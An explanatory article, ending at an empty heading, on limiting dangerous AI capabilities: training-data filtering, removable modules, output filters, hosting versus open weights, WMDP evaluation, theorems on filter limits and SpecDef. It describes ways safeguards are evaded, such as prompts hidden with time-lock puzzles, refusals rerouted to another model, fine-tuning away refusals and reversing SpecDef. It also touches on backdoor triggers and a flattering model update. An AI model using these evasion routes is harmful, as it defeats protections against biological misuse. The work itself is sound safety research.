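# Limiting what an AI model can do: controls in the weights, filters around the model, and the choice to release weights openly

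## Four places to put a limit, and which of them survive publication of the weights

Some abilities of AI models are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. A developer has four main ways to try to keep such an ability from some users while leaving it to others. It can leave the relevant text out of training, train the knowledge into a part of the network that it can later delete, screen the finished model's inputs and outputs, or keep the model on its own servers so that people can use it only remotely.

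Much depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An ability that only hosted models have today may therefore soon appear in a model that anyone can download.

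### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model is a neural network, and its weights distinguish it from other networks of the same design. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, and each sets the strength of one connection between two processing nodes. The model uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text.

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data, such as one hospital's radiology reports. It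 costs far less, so people who can't afford to build a model can still modify an existing one.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which picks out the earlier words that matter for the current one, and a block of neurons that processes the result. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several parallel ones, the "experts", and a small router that sends each word fragment to a few of them. Training adjusts the router to make whatever assignments improve prediction, so knowledge of virology will not reliably collect in one expert that the developer could delete.

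### One virology model, three kinds of customer

A developer whose model is good at virology might want three versions of it. The version for hospitals would help with diagnosis and treatment. The version for vetted laboratories would also cover the techniques for altering viruses that vaccine research depends on. The public version would answer only ordinary questions about influenza. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call the set of capabilities switched on in one version a capability profile.

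With training-data filtering, the developer removes text on the chosen subject before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. The drawback is that each training run produces a model with only one set of capabilities. A company that wants one version with advanced virology, for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and another without it has to train two models, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains. Each additional version requires another run at frontier prices.

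Removable modules are meant to get the same result from a single training run. The developer adds a few small groups of neurons to every layer and directs what the model learns from text labeled "virology" into the virology group. This is called gradient routing. The data's label determines where the knowledge goes, whereas in a mixture-of-experts model the router does. If the developer deletes the module after training, the capability should go with it. One module for clinical virology and another for laboratory techniques would give four combinations, of which this developer needs three. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, worked on the method with the research firm AE Studio but has not applied it to any production model.

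A post-hoc filter doesn't change the model. A separate classifier examines what users type, what the model writes back or the model's internal activity, and blocks what it flags. With one set of weights, the developer can make the filter strict for the public, looser for hospitals and turn it off for vetted laboratories. Serving all three this way costs less than with any other control. But any request the filter lets through reaches a model that still has all its knowledge.

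Hosting prevents users from removing the filter and lets the developer ask who a customer is before deciding what to serve, but it doesn't block anything by itself. For example, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving everyday users a model with the hazardous knowledge suppressed and giving approved users, such as virology researchers, the unrestricted model.

| Control | Where it sits | When it acts | Who can switch it off |
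|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | In the collection of training text | Before pretraining | Nobody, though a downloader can teach the subject afresh |
| Removable module | In designated neurons in every layer | During pretraining, with deletion afterwards | The developer, by leaving the module in; once the weights are out without it, a downloader can only teach the subject afresh |
| Post-hoc filter | Around the model, as a separate program | At every request | The developer of a hosted model; anyone who runs a downloaded one |
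| Hosting | On the developer's servers | For as long as the weights stay there | The developer, by publishing; a thief, by copying |

### What publication changes

A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, and honest users may welcome it. But the filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can choose to leave the filter off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain them to remove refusals or add a harmful skill.

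The developer also cannot take a model back once its weights are published. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Platforms that distribute models can delete their copies, which stops many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

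The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can monitor how it is used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company spotted and disrupted over eight months. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. One case is close to the virology example. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, with a focus on its transmissibility and its ability to evade immunity. Anthropic granted that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The company has since restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions in its newer models.

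This kind of control has gaps. A company's filter covers only that company's model. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI* reports that researchers in one of the cases were using a third-party platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model. Hosting also works only while the weights stay on the company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

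Hosting also has drawbacks for the customers in the example. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines never has to send patient records to anyone else's server. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways an API does not permit, and groups that could not afford to train a model can adapt one to a neglected language or a narrow medical task. A developer weighing these benefits also has to estimate the release's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the dangers existing models and tools already pose.

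### Suppressed, removed, never learned

A model may give no useful answer to a question about dangerous virology for at least three reasons, which look alike to the user.

The developer may have suppressed the capability. Refusal training does this by teaching a model to decline harmful requests, while the knowledge stays in the weights. A filter added after training also suppresses the capability, from outside the model. Unlearning methods try to erase chosen knowledge by changing a trained model's parameters, but Roland and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples rapidly brought the supposedly erased knowledge back. The developer may instead have removed the capability by deleting the parameters that held it. Or the model may never have learned it, because the relevant text was left out of its training data.

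Refusal training and unlearning change the weights, so they are still present in a published model, but that doesn't mean they survive publication, because a downloader can fine-tune the model. Teaching a model a capability it never had should take much more data than recovering one that was only suppressed. Deleting a module should also force the downloader to teach the capability again, provided that the knowledge was collected in that module and did not leak into the rest of the network.

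### Attackers, ordinary downloaders and authorised users

An outside attacker wants a capability they have no permission to use. If the model is hosted, they have to use the same interface as everybody else and reword or split up their requests, or pose as a legitimate customer. Anthropic describes criminals who used one victim's stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks. An attacker who has downloaded the model doesn't need to pose as anyone and can retrain it in private.

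Someone who downloads a model with no harmful intent can still break a safeguard by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by fine-tuning their models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles with no special biology content. A method that had suppressed biology knowledge after training quickly stopped working, while models trained on filtered text kept their low biology scores. This matters a good deal for the hospital in the example, because routine adaptation could break a safeguard without anyone intending harm or noticing.

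The authorised user is the vetted laboratory, which needs the same knowledge that must be kept from attackers. This user is easy to forget when comparing safeguards. A developer who offers only a model that knows no advanced virology protects very well against attackers, but also gives up the legitimate use, because the model is useless to the laboratory.

### How researchers measure removal

Researchers call the subject they are trying to remove the forget domain, and everything they are trying to keep the retain domain. They need evidence on both, because damaging the whole model would also remove its knowledge of a forget domain such as virology.

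The most direct measure is prediction loss. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. High loss on virology papers means that the model predicts them badly. Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects, so Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio. They take an ordinary model trained on everything and record its learning curve *L*, which gives its loss on the subject after each training step. They then find the step at which that ordinary model was as good, or as bad, as the model under test:

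$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the tested model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}$$

A ratio of 0.2 on virology would mean that the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after a fifth of its training. The ideal is 0 on the forget domain and at least 1 on the retain domain. In practice, even a model that never trained on the forget domain scores above 0. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because predicting a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. It therefore makes sense to compare a removal method with a model that never trained on the subject.

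Loss is a poor measure of whether a model can answer a question, so most work on this problem uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test that Li and colleagues built with specialists for more than $200,000. Its questions cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and each has four choices, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the publicly released set.

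The benchmark is rightly called a proxy, because its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. The designers removed sensitive and export-controlled information, since a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Recalling facts also requires much less than carrying out a project. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps that a weapon requires. They put more trust in a low score, as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help.

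Even the low score needs careful interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer, so a low score only describes how a model performs without such a passage. They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model that has lost every relevant fact could still score in the forties. To address this, they cut the set to 868 questions, removing those that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, and built a second version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side.

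The usual test for the retain domain is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an unlearning paper from November, still reports success as a lower WMDP score with a preserved MMLU score. But an average over 57 subjects can hide serious damage to one of them, most likely to harmless biology that overlaps with the dangerous kind. This overlap is called entanglement. O'Brien and colleagues handle it by reporting results on 53 subjects that exclude the closely related biology, and reporting school and college biology separately as knowledge they want to keep.

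None of these scores, measured once, shows whether a capability is missing or only suppressed. Researchers test for that by fine-tuning the model on the forget domain and measuring how much data or how many steps it takes for the capability to return. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats this kind of fine-tuning attack as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

Studies differ widely in how much fine-tuning they allow the attacker. Roland and colleagues allow about half a million tokens, and say that with much more, some recovery is likely even in a model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues go up to 305 million, some 600 times as many. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little without the number of tokens tested. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic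 aim is to make the job onerous. They doubt that present methods manage even this, because thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The real obstacle for an attacker may be getting suitable training text, though they say it remains unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

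## What theory says about filters and about weights that resist retraining

One group of researchers studied filters around a model, and another studied weights that a developer has altered before release so that fine-tuning fails. Both proved limits on what these safeguards can do, but how much those limits matter to the developer of the virology model depends on the assumptions behind the proofs.

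The work on filters comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can make it safe if the filter's builder has only black-box access. This means the builder can send the model prompts and read the answers but can't look inside.

### A puzzle that takes a fixed time to solve

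The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to solve it. Extra computers don't speed this up, because each step uses the result of the one before.

In the standard version the sender multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solver has to square *r* over and over, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

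$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The sender knows *p* and *q*, so they can replace the exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, if *p* = 11, *q* = 13, *r* = 2 and *t* = 100, then *n* is 143 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 120. Dividing 2<sup>100</sup> by 120 leaves 16, so the sender only needs 2<sup>16</sup> mod 143, which is 42. That takes four squarings instead of 100. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from *n*. The sender encrypts a message with the answer as the key, and the message stays secret until somebody has done the squarings.

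Ball and colleagues assume, based on decades of cryptographic practice, that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but nobody has proved this. They also note that quantum algorithms would break this version of the puzzle.

### Why a fast filter can miss a harmful prompt

Suppose the public version of the virology model receives a stream of innocent questions about influenza. The filter has to let nearly all of them through, since a filter that blocks everything is useless. The theorem also requires very many possible innocent questions, because the attacker hides a message in the choice of which one to ask.

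A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker in the proof has a model write an innocent-looking question about influenza, but replaces the random numbers with a time-lock puzzle and an encrypted harmful request. Anyone without the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the replacements from random numbers, so the question looks like any other question about influenza.

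The proof also needs a model that can answer the request hidden in such a question. Ball and colleagues construct one that recovers the numbers used to generate the question, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. Given an ordinary question, the model almost always finds no hidden request and answers as the original model would. No filter that runs much faster than this model can reliably distinguish questions with a hidden request from ordinary ones.

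"Much faster" here means that if the model can spend *t* steps on each token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*<sup>ε</sup> steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model with a million steps per token would defeat filters limited to well under a thousand steps.

The gap in computing power matters because a filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too. Developers keep filters small because a large one would delay every answer and make it more expensive. The published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's Llama Guard 4, a filter with around 12 billion parameters, and notes that models like GPT-5 are significantly larger. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) adds that a model can work through a long chain of reasoning while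 it answers, whereas a filter is usually limited to a light classifier or a few calls to the model.

The theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a talk that Gluch gave at MIT, gives two objections to using one. A developer that could trust such a filter could serve it to users in place of the model, and a developer that couldn't would have to make the filter safe, which is the original problem. These objections seem to overlook how little an attacker can get from a large model that can only return "allow" or "block", however much virology it knows. Marinov and Fitzgerald do accept that carefully made prompts might fool this filter as well.

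Ball and colleagues also prove that even much more powerful filters fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key, though somebody must have built that key into the model. They prove that filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them can fail too, if the hidden message survives the rewriting. Some watermarks for AI-written text are durable in this way.

### Answers whose harm is hard to recognise

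A filter on the model's answers has more information to work with, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. Their second theorem is about answers whose harm shows only when somebody acts on them. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

They represent the eventual harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can access. They show that for any model, there is an altered model and a measure of harm such that the altered model's answers count as harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's answers. This holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model, because the puzzle is now inside the answer and only the measure of harm is allowed enough computing time to solve it.

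In the formal proof, solving that puzzle takes exponential time, far longer than any real user could wait. According to the 2025 paper, an easier puzzle would also work, but only against weaker filters. This matters little for a laboratory protocol for altering a virus, because a filter has a fair chance of recognising a protocol that a human reader can follow.

### How far the filter theorems reach

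The theorems in Ball and colleagues' paper support much weaker conclusions than the ones they draw. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. In the 2026 version, they go further and argue that at least as many resources must be invested in safety as in capability.

The authors admit that the model in the first proof is contrived, because somebody has to build it to look for hidden puzzles and carry out what it finds. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed theoretical. They also report small experiments in which disguised prompts got past lightweight filters, and Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes related work that got forbidden answers from commercial chatbots.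 In these cases, particular filters failed against particular disguises, and a developer can train a filter on a disguise it missed. The theorem is about disguises that no fast filter could learn to spot, and the experiments don't show an ordinary model responding to those.

The proof replaces an honest model with a malicious one, so, as Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, it doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is breakable. Quanta's headline, that every protection will have holes, overstates the theorem. How much the result matters depends on who is using the filter. A regulator who must vet a company's model from outside, without trusting the company, has reason to worry about a model like the one in the proof, and Ball and colleagues think that auditors should have access to the weights. A developer that trained its own virology model honestly and wants to guard it against misuse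 by the public has much less reason to worry. It still can't have a general proof that a filter that uses little compute works on every model, so it has to test its filter on its own model.

Another problem with the call for equal resources is that the theorem covers only filters that are weaker than the model by a power of the model's running time. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing budget is weaker only by a constant factor, so the theorem does not establish whether it would fail.

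Perhaps the most useful limit on the result is that it assumes the filter has only black-box access to the model. A developer can read its own model's internal activity while it answers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external guards as the best option under black-box access, but one that misses a rich source of information. If a model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, the decoded request probably leaves traces in that activity, and a classifier that reads them wouldn't need to decode the request itself.

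*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a proof that, for one simple kind of model, an attacker can plant a hidden trigger that a defender cannot feasibly detect, even with full access to the weights. The defender may still be able to remove the trigger without detecting it, which MIT's *Lecture 17* (2026) compares to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

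### Making weights slow to retrain

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, so its developer might instead alter the weights to stop fine-tuning from working. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how well this can work and a method called SpecDef (spectral deformation).

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the model's error. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. The largest safe step depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. The error can be like a ravine with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. A large step overshoots and lands higher up the opposite wall, and the next one lands higher still. Small steps avoid this but make progress along the floor slow, so the steepest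 direction limits the speed in all the others.

Rosati and colleagues prove that a model's greatest curvature has a lower bound that depends on its weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. If the developer makes the largest ones much larger, the curvature rises too. This change alone would break the model, so SpecDef adds a second matrix that shrinks the result by the same factor in the same directions.

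An example with two small matrices shows the effect. *W* is a layer of the original model, and *C* is an added layer that at first does nothing. SpecDef multiplies the larger singular value of *W* by 1,000 and makes *C* compensate:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2000&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; C'=\begin{pmatrix}0.001&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

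The outputs are the same as before. The input (1, 0) still gives (2, 0), and (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). Now suppose fine-tuning adds 0.01 to the top-left entry of the second matrix. Before SpecDef, this change would have moved the first output from 2 to 2.02. After SpecDef, it moves the output from 2 to 22.

If the error is half the squared difference from the desired output, the curvature for that entry is 2², or 4, before the change and 2,000², or 4 million, after it. Training is stable only while the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.0000005. This also slows learning on the input (0, 1), which SpecDef did not change. The curvature there is 1, so each step removes a share of the remaining error equal to the learning rate. The largest share a step can remove therefore falls from just under half to just under one part in two million.

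Rosati and colleagues say that many language models don't learn with a learning rate below about one millionth, because the updates are too small. The developer therefore tries to ensure that any rate high enough for an attacker to change the model's behavior would destroy the model.

### What SpecDef achieved, and what it costs honest users

The main test used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in which an unlearning method had already suppressed knowledge of biology. The model scored about 20% on the biology part of WMDP, and ordinary fine-tuning raised that above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues then multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by 10,000. At every learning rate they tried, fine-tuning then broke the model within about a dozen steps, and its score stayed near 20%. They count this as a success because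 a broken model is no use to an attacker.

They also tested ten earlier defences, all of which failed at some learning rate. The model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered text lasted longest. At the highest learning rate, it took 126 steps to pass 60%, while the others took between 20 and 66.

Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took under 15 seconds. Until somebody fine-tunes it, an altered model scores within about a point of the original on standard tests. But the multiplier has to be large enough. A multiplier of 10,000 protected the 20-billion-parameter model but 1,000 did not, and small multipliers can even speed up training.

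SpecDef currently blocks all fine-tuning, whatever the subject. This prevents fine-tuning from accidentally removing a safeguard, but the main drawback is that legitimate users cannot adapt the model either. The hospital in the virology example could run the model but could not fine-tune it on its own radiology reports. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues call the method a lock and compare it to digital rights management, the technology that stops people copying films. They hope that future versions can block training on chosen subjects only.

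### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety from security by whether someone is trying to defeat the protection. They offer SpecDef only for safety, where no one is, for reasons given in their last two theorems.

The first shows that, under standard assumptions about neural networks, enlarging the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. The second gives the price of reversing it. If the largest singular value is *M*, an attacker who makes the model about *k* times larger can bring that value down to

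$$M^{1/k}$$

When *M* is one million, tripling the model's size reduces the value to 100, and a sixfold increase reduces it to 10. The defender gains little by choosing a bigger multiplier, because raising *M* from a million to a trillion only doubles the *k* that the attacker needs.

The paper's experiments roughly agree with the theory. Applying SpecDef to every layer of a small model with 360 million parameters about doubled its size. Undoing the protection meant making the altered model about four times larger with a multiplier of 100,000, and ten times larger with a multiplier of 10 million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which is still within reach of an ordinary gaming computer. The same tenfold increase would be a serious expense for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But these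 figures may overstate what an attacker would need, because SpecDef doesn't hide the alteration, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker who recognises it could reverse it.

The result applies to any method that works by slowing training down. It doesn't rule out other kinds of protection, and Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at special hardware and forms of encryption.

### Training a comparable model from scratch

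No control inside a model's weights can stop someone who can train a similar model from scratch or distil the original by training a new model on its outputs. Rosati and colleagues exclude both kinds of attacker from their analysis. At most, such a control can make misuse as expensive as building another model. That limit is lower if a comparable unprotected model is already available to download.

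That upper limit is falling. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers Evo2, a model trained on genomes at an estimated cost of $10 million. It uses estimates from the research group Epoch that each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three, while better hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation for the same money. Together, these gains make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year, so a model like Evo2 would cost less than $100,000 within about four years. The figure for algorithms is uncertain, and with hardware gains alone the same fall would take more than a decade.

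By the post's estimate, a safeguard would have to cost about $700,000 to break today for that cost to stay above $10,000 for three years at the faster rate. The strongest safeguard discussed in the post, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered training data, had withstood only about $200 worth of fine-tuning, on a model with 7 billion parameters. For a model ten times as large to reach the target, the cost would have to be 3,500 times as high. The post's author knew of no published measurements of how the cost changes with model size, and suspected that larger models might relearn a subject from fewer examples. The need for expertise is also becoming less of a barrier, since AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for an attacker.

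### Knowledge the model never had

Neither set of theorems covers a model that never learned the dangerous subject. The filter proof constructs a model that answers a hidden request as well as the original model would answer the same request made openly. If the original cannot answer questions about advanced virology, an attacker can get a request past the filter and still learn nothing useful.

In the theory of retraining, the number of training steps an attacker needs depends on the curvature of the loss and on the distance between the current weights and weights that would do the attacker's task. Rosati and colleagues do not pursue distance as a defence, because a pretrained model usually starts close to whatever a user wants to teach it. That assumption is reasonable for suppressed knowledge but may not hold for a subject that was missing from the training data. Experiments are therefore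 needed to measure how much protection missing knowledge gives.

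## Experiments that leave dangerous subjects out of the training data

The obvious way to measure the effect of leaving a subject out of the training data is to train two copies of a model, one with text on the subject and one without, and then try to teach the subject to the second copy. Few groups have done this with models large enough to answer questions about virology, because each copy needs its own pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues did it for *Deep Ignorance*, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

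### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained mostly on web text, about 410 million documents. Running a large language model over all of them would cost far too much, so they began with a list of words. They took 15,231 scientific papers on the hazardous subjects in the biology part of WMDP and had a language model pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then checked whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in a collection of biology papers were in the hazardous ones. The final list had 6,178 terms, including the names of virus families and laboratory-grown cells.

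Any document with fewer than two listed terms stayed in the training set without further checks. About 92% of the web documents met this condition.

The remaining documents can go to a second stage, a small classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labeled documents. Most of their labeled examples were scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge can also appear in lectures, articles and exams, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms as extra examples. The classifier is meant to keep harmless text from being removed, such as a reminder to cover your cough so as not to spread pathogens. It gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and a document is removed if any passage scores above 0.0105. They set the threshold very low because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed under 1% of the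 web documents.

Running both stages over all the text took about a day and a half on 80 chips. Building and running the filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

The two main filtered models used only part of this pipeline. Training had a long phase on web text and a short final phase with more scientific papers and question-and-answer material. For both models, the web text was filtered with the keyword list alone. The classifier was used for only one model, in the final phase.

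### What the filtered models lost and kept

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a small part of their text twice to reach that total.

| Model | Web documents removed | Final-phase documents removed | WMDP biology, 868 hard-to-guess questions | WMDP biology, options never side by side | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
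| Keyword list throughout | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When a model never sees the answer options together, filtering lowers its score to about 25%, the same as guessing. On the hard-to-guess questions, the filtered model still scores nine or ten points above guessing, which could reflect leftover knowledge or leftover tricks for spotting the right option. To test whether the filtered models were simply unused to multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model nearly 99,000 practice questions, after removing any that touched on hazardous biology. Both scores rose by about two points, and the gap remained.

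General ability hardly changed. The average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the keyword list throughout and 57.9% with the classifier added.

These are weak models, though. The unfiltered one scores 53% on the full biology part of WMDP, while an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores 72%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the model passed 50% and used the rest of their budget for more filtering experiments. They therefore showed that a filter can keep out a modest amount of knowledge.

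### How long the ignorance lasts

To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP collection of hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after pretraining. The longest such attack they found in earlier work was 3,000 steps.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the same 305 million tokens as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run costs only about $50.

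The number of steps also depends on how the attacker trains. O'Brien and colleagues report results at a single learning rate, while Rosati and colleagues tried several and got a filtered model from this project past 60% on WMDP biology in 126 steps. The unfiltered model never scored that high, so Rosati and colleagues probably also used training text closer to the test. The model withstood 10,000 steps under one set of conditions, and O'Brien and colleagues say a different attack would probably do better.

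O'Brien and colleagues' better argument for filtering, which Casper and colleagues also make, is that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues already had the WMDP papers, but they think an attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to assemble a similar collection. Text that was actually dangerous, rather than a harmless stand-in, could be even harder to obtain.

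O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong names and numbers, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the WMDP score. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the model exploit patterns in the questions despite its false facts.

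### Information the model can look up

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, without any fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the abstract of one scientific paper. In the closed-book version of the test, a model sees only the question. In the open-book version, it also sees the abstract, and the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model.

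O'Brien and colleagues then combined filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining to scramble a model's internal activity when the text turns to a chosen subject. Models with both protections resisted the open-book questions. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defense they tested failed.

This is a serious problem for models that work as agents, since an agent with web access can find the abstracts itself. Filtering the training data then withholds only what a search would not find. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody with such a search tool could use it without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for single facts but is less convincing for a long project, where a beginner often struggles to know which of several hundred papers matter and how to put them together.

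The open-book test's questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a good score shows that a filtered model can understand an abstract, but not whether a model never trained on advanced virology could follow a specialist paper and apply it. Testing that would require giving filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and having them carry out long research tasks.

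The developer of a hosted model can make use of the loophole, because it decides what the model can search. It could offer a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a library of virology papers only for the vetted laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement. With an open-weight model, however, whoever downloads it decides what it can search.

### Filtering single tokens

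Filtering out whole documents is imprecise. If an article about water-saving farms mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to either remove the whole article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

Their models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show any real ability with weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighboring subject to keep. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

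Token filtering comes in two versions. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. Removal ignores those errors too, but also replaces the medical tokens with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Both versions need a label for every token. The labels must depend on context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, so a list of words isn't enough. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They found 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. This method was too slow for the whole training set, so they used it on a sample and trained a small classifier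 to reproduce the labels.

The largest models trained this way scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably outside biology and medicine. Their written answers to ordinary health questions were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults get botulism, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A filtered model, including the public version of the virology model, may answer questions on the missing subject with nonsense instead of declining.

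### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

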